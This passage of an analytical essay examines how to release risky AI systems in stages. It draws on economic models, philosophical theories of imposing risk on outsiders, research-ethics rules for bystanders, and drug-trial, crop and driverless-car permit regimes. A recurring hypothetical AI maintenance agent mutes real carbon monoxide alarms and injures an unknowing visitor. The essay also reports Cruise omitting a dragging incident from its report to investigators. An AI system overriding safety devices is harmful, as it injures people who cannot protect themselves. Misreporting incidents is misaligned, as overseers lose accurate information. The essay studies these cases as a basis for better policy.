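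The result depends heavily on k.

| Clear signs of harm at full release (k) | Best first step | Value of that step | Value of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1 | no release | 0 | −0.27 |

When k is 10 or less, the best first step is no longer small. When k is below about 1.9, no release of any size is worth making, because too many harmful systems would pass the trial. Catastrophes that happen once in a century and injuries that take five years to appear both have a k close to zero, so a developer can't justify a release as a way to learn about them.

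The reporting rate also changes k. With the earlier numbers, the maintenance agent injures 60 people in 30 days of full use. If 6% of those injuries lead to a report, and one report is enough to reveal the fault, k is 3.6 and the best first step is 57% of full use. If every injury leads to a report, k is 60 and the best first step is 8%. Better reporting therefore lets the developer learn the same thing while exposing far fewer people.

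Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, present a model of regulation in which the first users in a trial also reveal the most. When expected harm exceeds expected benefit and the developer can withdraw the system, the best policy is to limit the first release to a small group and let a regulator decide on wider use from the results. If nobody can reverse the release, they would allow it only when expected benefit already exceeds expected harm. They cite a real case of restricted release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

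Gans's own advice is closer to this than to his formula. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### What the models leave out

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, use "irreversible" to describe the adoption of a technology, not the injuries it causes. The maintenance agent is reversible in their sense because a building manager can switch it off. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, damage stops as soon as a sector goes back to the old technology, so the model includes no loss from the disaster for a sector that can switch back at once. Gans counts the damage done in the first period, but no loss from the injuries in the second.

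A planner can correct for this by counting the whole loss at the start. Suppose everyone injured in the first period suffers just as much in the second. First-period damage then rises from 5 to 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and the highest probability of harm at which full release makes sense falls from 0.32 to 0.18. At a 30% probability of harm, full release now loses 1.22. With k = 100, a small trial is still worth 0.54 at its best size, which falls from 5.4% to 4.1% of full use. Lasting injuries therefore weaken the case for full release far more than the case for a small trial, provided the trial would reveal the harm.

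Even after this correction, the formula counts injuries to people only as damage to subtract from the benefit. If full release of a harmful system would injure 1,000 people in the first period, a trial at 5.4% would injure 54. The formula gives the same answer whether those 54 are paid volunteers or visitors who have never heard of the system. It also gives the same answer when building managers receive the benefit and other people suffer the damage.

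Guerreiro and colleagues address the problem more directly by separating harm to users, who can decline to buy a product, from harm that users impose on everyone else. They find that an unregulated developer will test a risky system on more people than it should, because it ignores most of the harm to others and tends to be optimistic. But they also add all the gains and losses together, which is an ethical assumption that people who never agreed to the risk may reject.

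*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company's choice between deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. It finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, since a system installed today may capture little of next year's improvement. The model includes only the firm's own gains and losses, so a company could follow the paper's advice and still run a pilot that injures people outside the firm.

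### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes an official who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. Kalra, who co-wrote the calculation about test driving, and RAND colleague David Groves asked how many more people would die if the country held driverless cars back until they were nearly perfect. Their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, makes the strongest numerical case for early release.

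RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios for how self-driving cars might arrive, spread and improve. One policy allowed wide use once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the alternatives waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years it saved more lives in every combination tested, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

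Most of a saving that large has to come from assuming that cars improve faster once they are on the road. If driverless cars had replaced every human driver at once and stayed 10% safer, they would have prevented about 3,500 deaths a year at the 2015 rate, or roughly 106,000 in 30 years. Improvement through use is plausible for a fleet of cars that share what they learn. It is less certain for AI models, whose successors can be worse in important ways, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

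The permissive policy also requires somebody to know that the cars are 10% safer. By the rule of three, showing this from deaths alone would take about 306 million miles without a death, and a car that was 10% safer would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A car that was 90% safer would pass the same test 72% of the time. So the cars the permissive policy would admit are the hardest to tell apart from cars that are no safer than people, and a regulator could easily approve the wrong ones.

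The comparison between wide use now and wide use later is less relevant now, because companies have since introduced driverless taxis a few cities at a time. This lets people learn from real traffic without exposing the whole country to a bad design.

Whether the argument applies to another AI system depends on what people do without that system. If human caretakers mute real carbon monoxide alarms more often than the agent would, every month of delay injures tenants and visitors who would otherwise have been safe. The developer should therefore find out how often caretakers make that mistake before deciding to wait. xAI had no such reason to hurry, because nobody would have been injured by a few more months without a button for editing other people's photographs.

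## Justifying risk to people who have not agreed to it

Even if a release prevents more injuries than it causes, the people it injures can ask what entitled anyone to put them at risk. Citing the terms of service does not answer that question. The woman who was staying with her brother never agreed to the maintenance agent's terms. The building manager did, but had no authority to accept a risk of brain damage for her.

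Such terms may not even show that users have consented. A study published in 2014 reported that Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether moods spread between users. When critics objected, the researchers replied that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, argue that today's licence agreements fall short of informed consent. They say developers should at least tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a real chance to opt out.

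Requiring consent from everyone at risk would stop almost everything. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that any resident of a town could then forbid everyone else to drive there or to heat a house with coal. A right that covered only large risks would need a cut-off, and a principled one is hard to find. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition that condemns stealing even a pin sets no minimum size for a harm, so it can't easily set a minimum probability either.

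Hansson therefore starts from the view that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Anyone who wants to impose a risk has to give a good enough reason, and at least five kinds of reason might qualify.

### Total benefit

The simplest justification is that the release does more good than harm. This argument is most convincing when it covers a large number of cases. In one of Hansson's examples, a region would have 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. Chance largely evens out over so many accidents, so a regulator who chooses the lower expected number will actually save about a hundred people a year.

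But a total leaves out who benefits and who gets hurt. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. One repairman can stop it, with a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the managers can let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. On average, sending the repairman leads to 0.9 deaths and letting the gas out leads to 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. Many people would send him anyway, because refusing leads to about nine more deaths on average. The objection to totals is stronger when a factory's pollution harms only its neighbours and most of the profit goes to the rest of the country.

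Defenders of total benefit can reply that they support individual rights too. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* argues that rules that maximise well-being in the long run may let people refuse to take part in research, even when their refusal does more harm than good. A rule against imposing risks on outsiders could be justified in the same way. It would protect the factory's neighbours, but only as long as keeping the rule did more good than breaking it.

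### Better prospects for each person

Contractualism is the view that an action must be justifiable to each affected person individually, so many people's small gains can't simply be added up to outweigh one person's large loss. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this to risk by considering each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. If a release lowers everyone's chance of injury, nobody has a complaint against it in advance, even though somebody will be injured.

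Other contractualists think it is a mistake to judge a risk by people's prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that this approach has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should look at how people actually end up. The woman in the flat now has brain damage, and her good prospects beforehand do not help her.

Judging by outcomes has its own drawback, because it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities that most people consider permissible. Almost any activity kills somebody if enough people do it, and a death is worse than any one person's inconvenience. *The Luckless and the Doomed* admits this problem, even though it defends judging by outcomes.

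Some philosophers have looked for a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the injuries people suffer and the risks they have to live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a person's complaint when the risk is objective, but not when the uncertainty comes only from our ignorance.

That distinction could matter a great deal for software. Suppose the agent mutes every alarm that has a dusty sensor. The tenants with dusty sensors lose their protection on the day the agent arrives, though nobody knows it. Whether their boilers will leak is still partly a matter of chance, but their alarms will not work if they do. Their complaint is therefore stronger than the average risk across all tenants suggests.

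### Reciprocal risks

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people who impose similar risks on each other have no special claim against one another. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, but a pilot who flies over a house endangers people inside who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. Fletcher used this difference to decide who should pay after an accident, but it also offers a reason to permit some risks, including those of ordinary driving.

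Hansson objects that a rule of this kind lets people exchange "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone who uses it lives beside another factory that makes something you need. Each of you takes a risk for the other's benefit, but the risks come from different sources. A defender of reciprocity can widen the rule to cover such exchanges, but must then show that they are roughly even. Even the wider rule fits AI poorly, because the visitor puts the developer at no risk.

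### Compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered letting people infringe others' rights without asking, provided that they pay full compensation. This is attractive because the victim ends up no worse off and the person who causes the harm pays for it. But Nozick saw that compensation was not enough, because people would still fear being hurt even if they expected to be paid. The problem is worse when an injury is irreversible and no payment can leave the victim as well off as before.

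Compensation can be one condition of imposing a risk without being the whole justification. Societies expect drivers to carry insurance, but they permit driving even though nobody can compensate the dead. Something else must therefore justify the risk, and some justifications are hard to reconcile with a duty to pay compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's kind of contractualism can't explain why victims are owed anything. If the release was fair to everyone in advance, it is unclear what the developer is paying for.

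### A fair social practice

Hansson's own answer is that a risk to a person is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. If each risk had to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed to it, road traffic would have to end, because a stranger's driving is usually no use to you. Requiring only that the whole system benefit the person permits traffic and the two factories. But it also permits a society in which one class leads a protected life and another does all the dangerous work, in return for being slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson requires fairness to rule this out.

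A developer could abuse this rule by describing the system very broadly. Everyone benefits from technological progress, so almost any release might seem to belong to a practice that benefits its victims. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs to be more specific. Even so, it requires the developer to show that exposing Ms Smith to the risk is acceptable, not just that the risk is acceptable in general.

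*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests starting by listing who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who makes the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. With the maintenance agent, the building manager decides and benefits, while the visitor, who has no say and may not benefit, can be poisoned.

### Two cases with numbers

In the first invented case, a city's million inhabitants all live in managed buildings and visit one another. Human caretakers mute real carbon monoxide alarms often enough to cause 30 permanent injuries a year. The agent would cause 10, cutting each person's annual risk from 30 to 10 in a million.

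In the second, an AI agent takes over the valves of a chemical plant. A million customers save £20 a year each, or £20 million in total. The plant's 500 neighbours buy nothing from it, and each now has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of permanent lung damage. That is half an injury a year on average. If an injury counts as a loss of £10 million, the neighbours lose £5 million a year and the net gain is still £15 million.

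| Justification | The people at risk also gain | A small group bears the risk and gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Survives: 20 fewer injuries a year | Survives: a net gain of £15 million a year |
| Better prospects, judged in advance | Survives: everyone's risk falls by two-thirds | Fails: each neighbour expects to lose £10,000 a year and gain nothing |
| Better prospects, judged by outcomes | Probably survives: without the agent, other people suffer equally bad injuries | Fails: lung damage is far worse than losing £20 |
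| Reciprocal risks | Fails in Fletcher's form: inhabitants do not endanger the developer | Fails |
| Compensation | Not enough alone: money can't undo the injury | Not enough alone |
| Fair social practice | Survives if the risk is spread fairly | Fails unless the neighbours get a fair share of benefits from elsewhere |

The agent makes different mistakes from the caretakers, so the ten people it injures in the first case are almost certainly not ten of the thirty the caretakers would have injured. Nearly all ten would have been safe without the agent. Frick's approach can still justify the agent to them, because nobody could have known in advance who they would be.

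The two ways of judging prospects give different verdicts if the agent saves money rather than lives. Suppose it saves each of a million inhabitants £50 a year but adds a 10 in a million risk of brain damage. Anyone who values avoiding the injury at less than £5 million has better prospects with the agent. Judged by outcomes, though, the release is wrong, because ten people suffer brain damage to spare each of the others a £50 loss.

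Total benefit is the only test on which the second case is close. According to Hansson, most proposals for the level below which a risk of death can be ignored set it at one in 100,000 or one in a million, and proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. Lung damage is less bad than death, but the neighbours' risk is ten times the highest of these levels. The plant would also have a 61% chance of injuring nobody in its first year, so its owners might easily think the neighbours had nothing to complain about.

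The owners could pay each neighbour £12,000 a year in advance. That would cost £6 million, leave £14 million of the customers' savings, and give every neighbour better prospects by the owners' valuation. But some neighbours may not want to risk their health for that amount. If everyone is free to refuse the offer and everyone accepts it, the owners have obtained consent.

Grok's editing button resembles the second case, because the women and children in the photographs gained nothing from it. The woman in the flat could fit either case. She shares in the benefit if agents like this one also make her building safer, but if she is visiting from a town where nobody uses them, she bears the risk only for other people's benefit.

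### When the first victims supply the information

Learning by release raises an objection that ordinary risky products don't raise so directly. The developer learned from the woman's injury how to protect later tenants, and she can object that it used her as a test subject without asking. Her objection holds even though the people who benefit are tenants and visitors much like her. Chwang, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Research*, criticises US research rules for assuming that harmful research on a vulnerable group is easier to justify when the beneficiaries share the vulnerability. Chwang argues that harming one person to benefit another doesn't become more justifiable when the two have something in common.

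The developer can reply that it did not single her out or want her to be hurt, and that it would have preferred the alarm to work. Some research ethicists make a similar distinction between a study's subjects, whom researchers use to get their results, and bystanders, who happen to be at risk. On this view, researchers need bystanders' consent less often, because the study would work just as well without them.

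This is a good reply when the developer releases a product because it is useful and learns from accidents only incidentally, but it is much weaker when the developer releases the product in order to learn. In Gans's model, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period because harm reveals that the technology is dangerous. If the developer needs injuries as data, the injured are closer to test subjects than to bystanders. The developer can weaken this objection by learning from harmless failures instead, such as the agent muting a gas alarm when there was no gas.

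Limiting a trial also singles people out to some extent. If the developer tries the agent in 1% of buildings, far fewer people get hurt, but the people in those buildings bear the whole risk while everyone else waits for a tested product. Drawing the buildings by lot would at least give everyone the same chance of being in the trial. Choosing the buildings where tenants are least likely to complain would be hard to defend on any of these theories, except perhaps a crude version of the total-benefit theory.

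### How research ethics treats outsiders

Medical researchers have the same problem, and until recently they paid it little attention. At a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman defined bystander risk as the prospect of harm to identifiable people or groups, other than the subjects, that results directly from the research and not from the knowledge it produces. OHRP published a summary of the workshop, *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021).

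One example from the workshop closely resembles the case of the woman in the flat. A university equips some student rooms to reuse waste water in showers and toilets. The students who live there consent, receive compensation, and know not to drink the water or brush their teeth with it, but their visitors don't know that the water is reused.

The main US rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, give almost no protection to bystanders, people who are not in a study but may be affected by it. Bioethicist Seema Shah told a workshop of the US Office for Human Research Protections that the rules mention third-party risk only for fetuses and breastfeeding infants. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* adds that US standards set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* found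 that guidance elsewhere varies widely, with some sources hardly considering bystanders and others protecting them more than they protect participants.

In 2016, a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus raised the question of whether a study may put people at risk who have not agreed to it. An expert panel chaired by Shah thought the risks to the volunteers could be justified if they consented. But nobody knew how long an infected volunteer could pass on the virus, which can harm a fetus. The panel recommended keeping the risk to outsiders near zero, which was impossible at the time. It also doubted the value of the study, because vaccine developers did not plan to wait for the results. The National Institutes of Health put the trial on hold.

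Holly Fernandez Lynch, who also served on the panel, later questioned its near-zero standard at the OHRP workshop. US rules generally let researchers enrol people without consent if the risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. Fernandez Lynch saw no reason to protect outsiders more than these participants. Injury law is looser still. It lets people impose any reasonable risk on others, and what is reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether a safer alternative exists, and whether those at risk can protect themselves. Which standard is right depends on whether research deserves special treatment. An AI company is likely to prefer the injury law standard, but a visitor who has never heard of the agent cannot protect herself, and under injury law that counts against the company.

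*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the US government advisory committee SACHRP, takes a narrower approach. It recommends that review boards, the committees that approve research on people, examine risks to outsiders only when these are more than minimal. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued at the workshop that outsiders have at least as strong a claim to protection as subjects do. He thought review boards were too overburdened to take this on and would probably do it badly, though he could not name a better institution.

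For now, as Shah put it in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, "no one is on the hook". *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) suggests a new approach. As UW Medicine describes it, research funders would watch for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, or whose risks are contentious and whose value to society is very uncertain. Independent reviewers would then examine each such study and publish their opinion.

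### Emergency research without consent

American law permits some dangerous research on people who can't agree to it. For example, a patient with a severe head injury may need an experimental treatment within minutes, while unconscious and before anyone can reach a relative. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* covers such research. The Food and Drug Administration's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which introduced the regulation, called it a narrow exception. A review board, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in the study, must find that the study meets seven conditions. The table applies them to a trial of the maintenance agent.

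| Condition | Would a trial of the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and finding out what works requires the study | No: a gas leak endangers life, but ordinary alarms already work |
| 2. Consent is not feasible: patients are too ill to give it, treatment can't wait for a representative, and researchers can't identify likely patients beforehand | Only in part: nobody can list all future visitors, but the developer can ask the tenants |
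| 3. Patients may benefit directly, animal and other earlier studies support this, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment | Only with good evidence that the agent is safer than a caretaker |
| 4. The study would be impracticable without the exception | Probably not: the trial could start in buildings where every tenant agrees |
| 5. Researchers define how long the treatment can still work, and commit to seeking a representative's consent within that time | There is no close equivalent, though the developer could warn visitors when they arrive |
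| 6. The board has approved a consent form for use whenever consent is feasible, and a procedure for relatives to object | The developer could easily arrange this for tenants |
| 7. Researchers consult the community, publish the plan and risks beforehand and the results afterwards, set up an independent committee to monitor the data, and try to ask a relative about objections if no representative is available | Mostly yes, at modest cost |

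The regulation also requires a procedure for telling patients or their families about the study as soon as possible, including that patients can leave without penalty. The sponsor must apply separately to the regulator, even if it is already testing the same product in another study. A board that refuses approval must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them on to the regulator and to any other board asked to review a substantially equivalent study. A similar duty for AI companies would make it harder for them to quietly move a rejected trial to another city.

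Fernandez Lynch considers this exception a poor analogy for bystanders, and the third condition shows why. The patients may benefit from the treatment, whereas a bystander may gain nothing. Anyone using the regulation to defend an AI release would have to show that the people at risk need the system and have no good alternative. The seventh condition is easier to apply to AI, because a developer could do everything it requires.

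### Technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a technology with little operating history is an experiment on society. Individual consent can't govern such experiments because developers can't find everyone affected, each person would have a veto, and the information people need for an informed choice may not exist yet.

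An older engineering textbook by Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a representative group consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel points out that if the group must be unanimous, any one member can still veto the risk, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still consent. He instead proposes sixteen conditions, which he derived from the ethics of medical experiments.

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
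|---|---|
| Avoid harm | (1) No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; (2) monitoring that respects privacy; (3) ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment; (4) containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; (5) deliberate scaling up, to prevent large-scale harm and improve learning; (6) flexibility, without locking society into the technology; (7) no damage to society's resilience |
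| Do good | (8) A reasonable expectation of social benefit; (9) clear responsibility for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment |
| Respect autonomy | (10) Information for the people affected; (11) approval by democratically legitimate bodies; (12) influence over the experiment for its subjects; (13) a way for them to withdraw |
| Be just | (14) Extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people, or their exclusion; (15) a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; (16) reversible harm or, where that is impossible, compensation |

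The eleventh condition replaces individual consent with public approval. Since a majority could vote to sacrifice a minority, the next five conditions protect the people who bear the risk. Even if the whole country voted for the chemical plant, it would fail the fifteenth condition. xAI would have failed the first condition, because it could have read its own logs before adding the button.

Two of the conditions give less protection than they seem to. A visitor can't withdraw from an experiment she doesn't know about. The last condition allows compensation when harm can't be reversed, so an irreversible injury doesn't by itself make an experiment unacceptable. The earlier conditions have to prevent such injuries.

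Millar and Heppner propose only three principles for testing robots and AI in public: informed consent, the existing standard of care, and reporting of harmful events. They illustrate the second with a 2018 death in Arizona. Uber was testing self-driving software in a Volvo and had switched off the car's own collision detection and emergency braking, saying this would make erratic driving less likely. The software failed to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian as she crossed the road, the distracted safety driver did not brake in time, and the car killed her. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

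Medical researchers are not normally allowed to withhold an effective existing treatment to test a new one. Millar and Heppner argue that people on the road should likewise keep the benefit of safety features that already work, however inconvenient this is for the company. A researcher at an American road-safety institute thought that Volvo's system might have prevented the death.

This principle protects outsiders more than the other two do. Herzberg had no chance to opt out of the test, and a report of her death could protect only other people. A working brake might have saved her, and it would not have required her consent. The maintenance agent's developer could follow this principle by leaving every carbon monoxide alarm able to sound, whatever the agent concludes about it.

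### What to do when consent is impossible

A developer who can't ask everyone can still consult people like those who will be at risk. For the maintenance agent, these include tenants, home carers, delivery drivers and people who often stay with relatives. James Lavery, a global health ethicist, told the OHRP workshop that researchers too often consult people after fixing the plan and the budget, when those consulted can no longer change anything. Hausman was more sceptical of consultation, since some communities have no one who can speak for them. Visitors to blocks of flats are an extreme example of such a group. Meeting twenty of them can improve the plan, but it doesn't give the developer permission from the rest.

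The developer should also publish the risk in a form that people can act on. Shah is particularly concerned about unusual risks because people can't take precautions against something they have never heard of. A notice at the entrance could explain that software manages the alarms, how often it has failed, and whom to call, so that a visitor could bring a portable alarm or stay elsewhere. Publishing the risk does not make the visitor responsible for it, since they may arrive at midnight and never read the notice.

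A trial can start where the people at risk have agreed to it. Studies that deliberately infect volunteers often confine the risk to them by keeping outsiders away. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* describes researchers isolating infected volunteers and running malaria studies in cities without the mosquitoes that spread the disease. Some ethicists would have researchers ask outsiders for consent when they can identify those at risk. The agent's developer could likewise begin in buildings where every tenant has agreed, and ask the tenants to tell overnight guests about the trial. Such buildings may be better maintained than most, so a good result there would be weaker evidence about other buildings.

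Finally, outsiders need a way to stop the trial. Giving each of them a veto would bring back the problem with driving. A workable substitute is an independent committee that can suspend the trial, accepts complaints from anyone, and must answer them quickly. Millar and Heppner suggest halting tests automatically once reports of harm pass an agreed threshold. For an irreversible injury, that threshold might have to be a single case, or even a single muted alarm that hurt nobody. The developer could also put a switch in every flat to take that flat's alarm out of the agent's control. But the visitor was asleep when the agent muted a real alarm, so a switch would have helped her only if someone had used it before she went to bed.

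## Widening use in stages, with a decision at each stage

Drug companies have to test new medicines in stages, and an outsider can stop them at several points. Many proposals for regulating AI borrow from this procedure, and its decades of use offer evidence of when testing in stages protects people and when it doesn't.

### How drug trials widen

A drug company first tests a compound on cells and animals. In the United States, it then sends the results and a plan for the first human trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to block the trial. Three phases of human trials normally follow. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to 100, 300 and 3,000 people taking the drug.

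| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Injury rate still plausible if nobody is injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 3 in 100 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms, compared with a placebo or an existing treatment? | 1 in 1,000 |

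If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will not see a single case. Approval therefore does not guarantee that a drug is free of rare dangers.

Researchers write down in advance what will make them stop. In many early cancer trials, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three reacts severely. Two severe reactions end the increases. If a dose causes severe reactions in a share q of patients, the chance of going higher is

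(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)⁵

That is 91% when q is 10%, 49% when q is 30%, and 8% when q is 60%. The rule is crude and sometimes lets a bad dose through, but it prevents researchers from deciding after a bad reaction that the reaction didn't count.

Large trials usually have an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each group while the company and the treating doctors do not. The more often the board checks the results, the more likely it is to see a striking difference that is due to chance. With five looks at the data, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of seeming to work at least once. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence to stop a trial early because the drug works, but usually accept weaker evidence to stop it because the drug harms people.

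In December 2006, the board monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial and stopped developing the drug. Each group had about 7,500 people, so the difference was about four deaths per thousand patients, far too small to detect in a phase 1 trial.

A board normally advises the company, but the FDA can also halt a trial. After phase 3, the company submits its evidence, and the FDA approves the drug, refuses it or asks for more evidence.

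### Why first doses are now spaced out

In March 2006, eight healthy men joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Two received a placebo. Staff gave the drug to the other six one after another, about ten minutes apart, at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes the six began to fall ill with a violent immune reaction, and their organs started to fail. All of them survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The tests on monkeys had not predicted the reaction because some of the animals' immune cells lack the molecule that the drug acts on.

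The trial had only six volunteers, but the dosing schedule removed most of the protection that a small trial should give. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so the last received the drug about 50 minutes after the first. If clear symptoms take an hour to appear, staff on that schedule will treat all six men before seeing any. If they had waited two hours between men, they would probably have injured only one.

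A British inquiry recommended waiting long enough between dosing one volunteer and the next to notice a reaction. It also recommended basing a risky drug's first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, rather than only on the doses animals survive. European guidelines adopted both recommendations in 2007.

A gap helps only if somebody has to look at the results before continuing. In a French trial of another drug in January 2016, a volunteer went to hospital one evening, and the next morning the other five in his group still received their scheduled dose. The first volunteer died a week after falling ill, and four of the other five developed symptoms.

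Software makes it easier to expand a release too quickly. A developer who installs a maintenance agent in a thousand buildings on one night has kept the release small but can't learn from the first building before exposing the last. The gap between stages should be longer than the detection lag, which is the time it takes someone to recognise the cause of an injury.

### Approval before the evidence is complete

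Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases early, based on a measurement that should predict a benefit. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of tumour growth, which researchers can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The programme grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying while they waited for complete evidence.

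The confirming trial sometimes comes late or fails to show a benefit. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found that it did not. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the maker objected, and Makena stayed on sale with FDA approval until April 2023, about four years after the best evidence indicated that it didn't work.

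Confirming trials are often late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirming trials, about a third of them past their planned completion date. Follow-up studies of ordinary drugs have a similar record. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 study commitments that companies owed for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26, and the FDA had yet to review another eight.

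A company with a drug already on sale gains little by finishing a study that might end its sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require companies to start the trial confirming a drug's benefit before approval. A permit that expires on a fixed date would go further, because delay would then cost the seller money. An AI developer that promises to study a system's effects after release should face the same kind of deadline.

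### Releasing modified organisms

Most people at risk from a drug trial have agreed to take part, but a genetically modified plant can spread pollen to neighbours who haven't agreed to its release. The European Union's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms addresses this with a "step by step" principle. A developer may reduce containment and increase the scale of a release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is safe for people and the environment.

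A crop typically moves from the laboratory and greenhouse to small field trials and then to sale. A national authority must approve a field trial, and the developer must report the results. Before sale, the developer must test the crop in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect. Permission to sell lasts at most ten years before renewal and comes with a monitoring plan.

The directive treats containment and scale separately, which is useful for AI too. The maintenance agent's developer can give the agent more control or put it in more buildings. If the developer does both in the same week and injuries follow, nobody will know which change to reverse.

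Small plots can also miss effects that depend on how people use a product. Between 2000 and 2002, British researchers split dozens of fields in half, sowing one half with herbicide-resistant beet, maize or rape and the other with an ordinary variety. The resistant beet and rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects around them because farmers could spray a stronger weedkiller over the growing crop, not because of the plants themselves. The effect appeared only when researchers tested the crop together with the way farmers would manage it.

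Under the European system, an authority that can refuse every next step may stop useful products as well as dangerous ones. In 2025 EU farmers still grew only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. The step-by-step principle is not the only reason, since some member states have banned cultivation, which they may do on grounds other than safety.

### Permits for driverless cars

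California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for self-driving cars to be tested with a safety driver, tested without one, and used by the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Because the cars needed permits, officials could stop them within about three weeks, but the officials depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened.

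Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025, and had been in about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. Such crashes are common enough that a difference this large is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the human death rate in the RAND calculation, there would be about 1.4 deaths on average over the same distance, so a car no safer than a human driver would have a 25% chance of causing no deaths. Waymo also made the comparison itself, chose the cities and changed its software during the period. Police reports, a main source for the human crash rate, miss many crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many.

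A low overall injury rate can also hide a particular fault. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. So few of Waymo's miles involve a stopped school bus that even a serious fault in that situation would barely change the overall rate. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of another company's cars, which need a record of their own.

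### Approval for frontier AI

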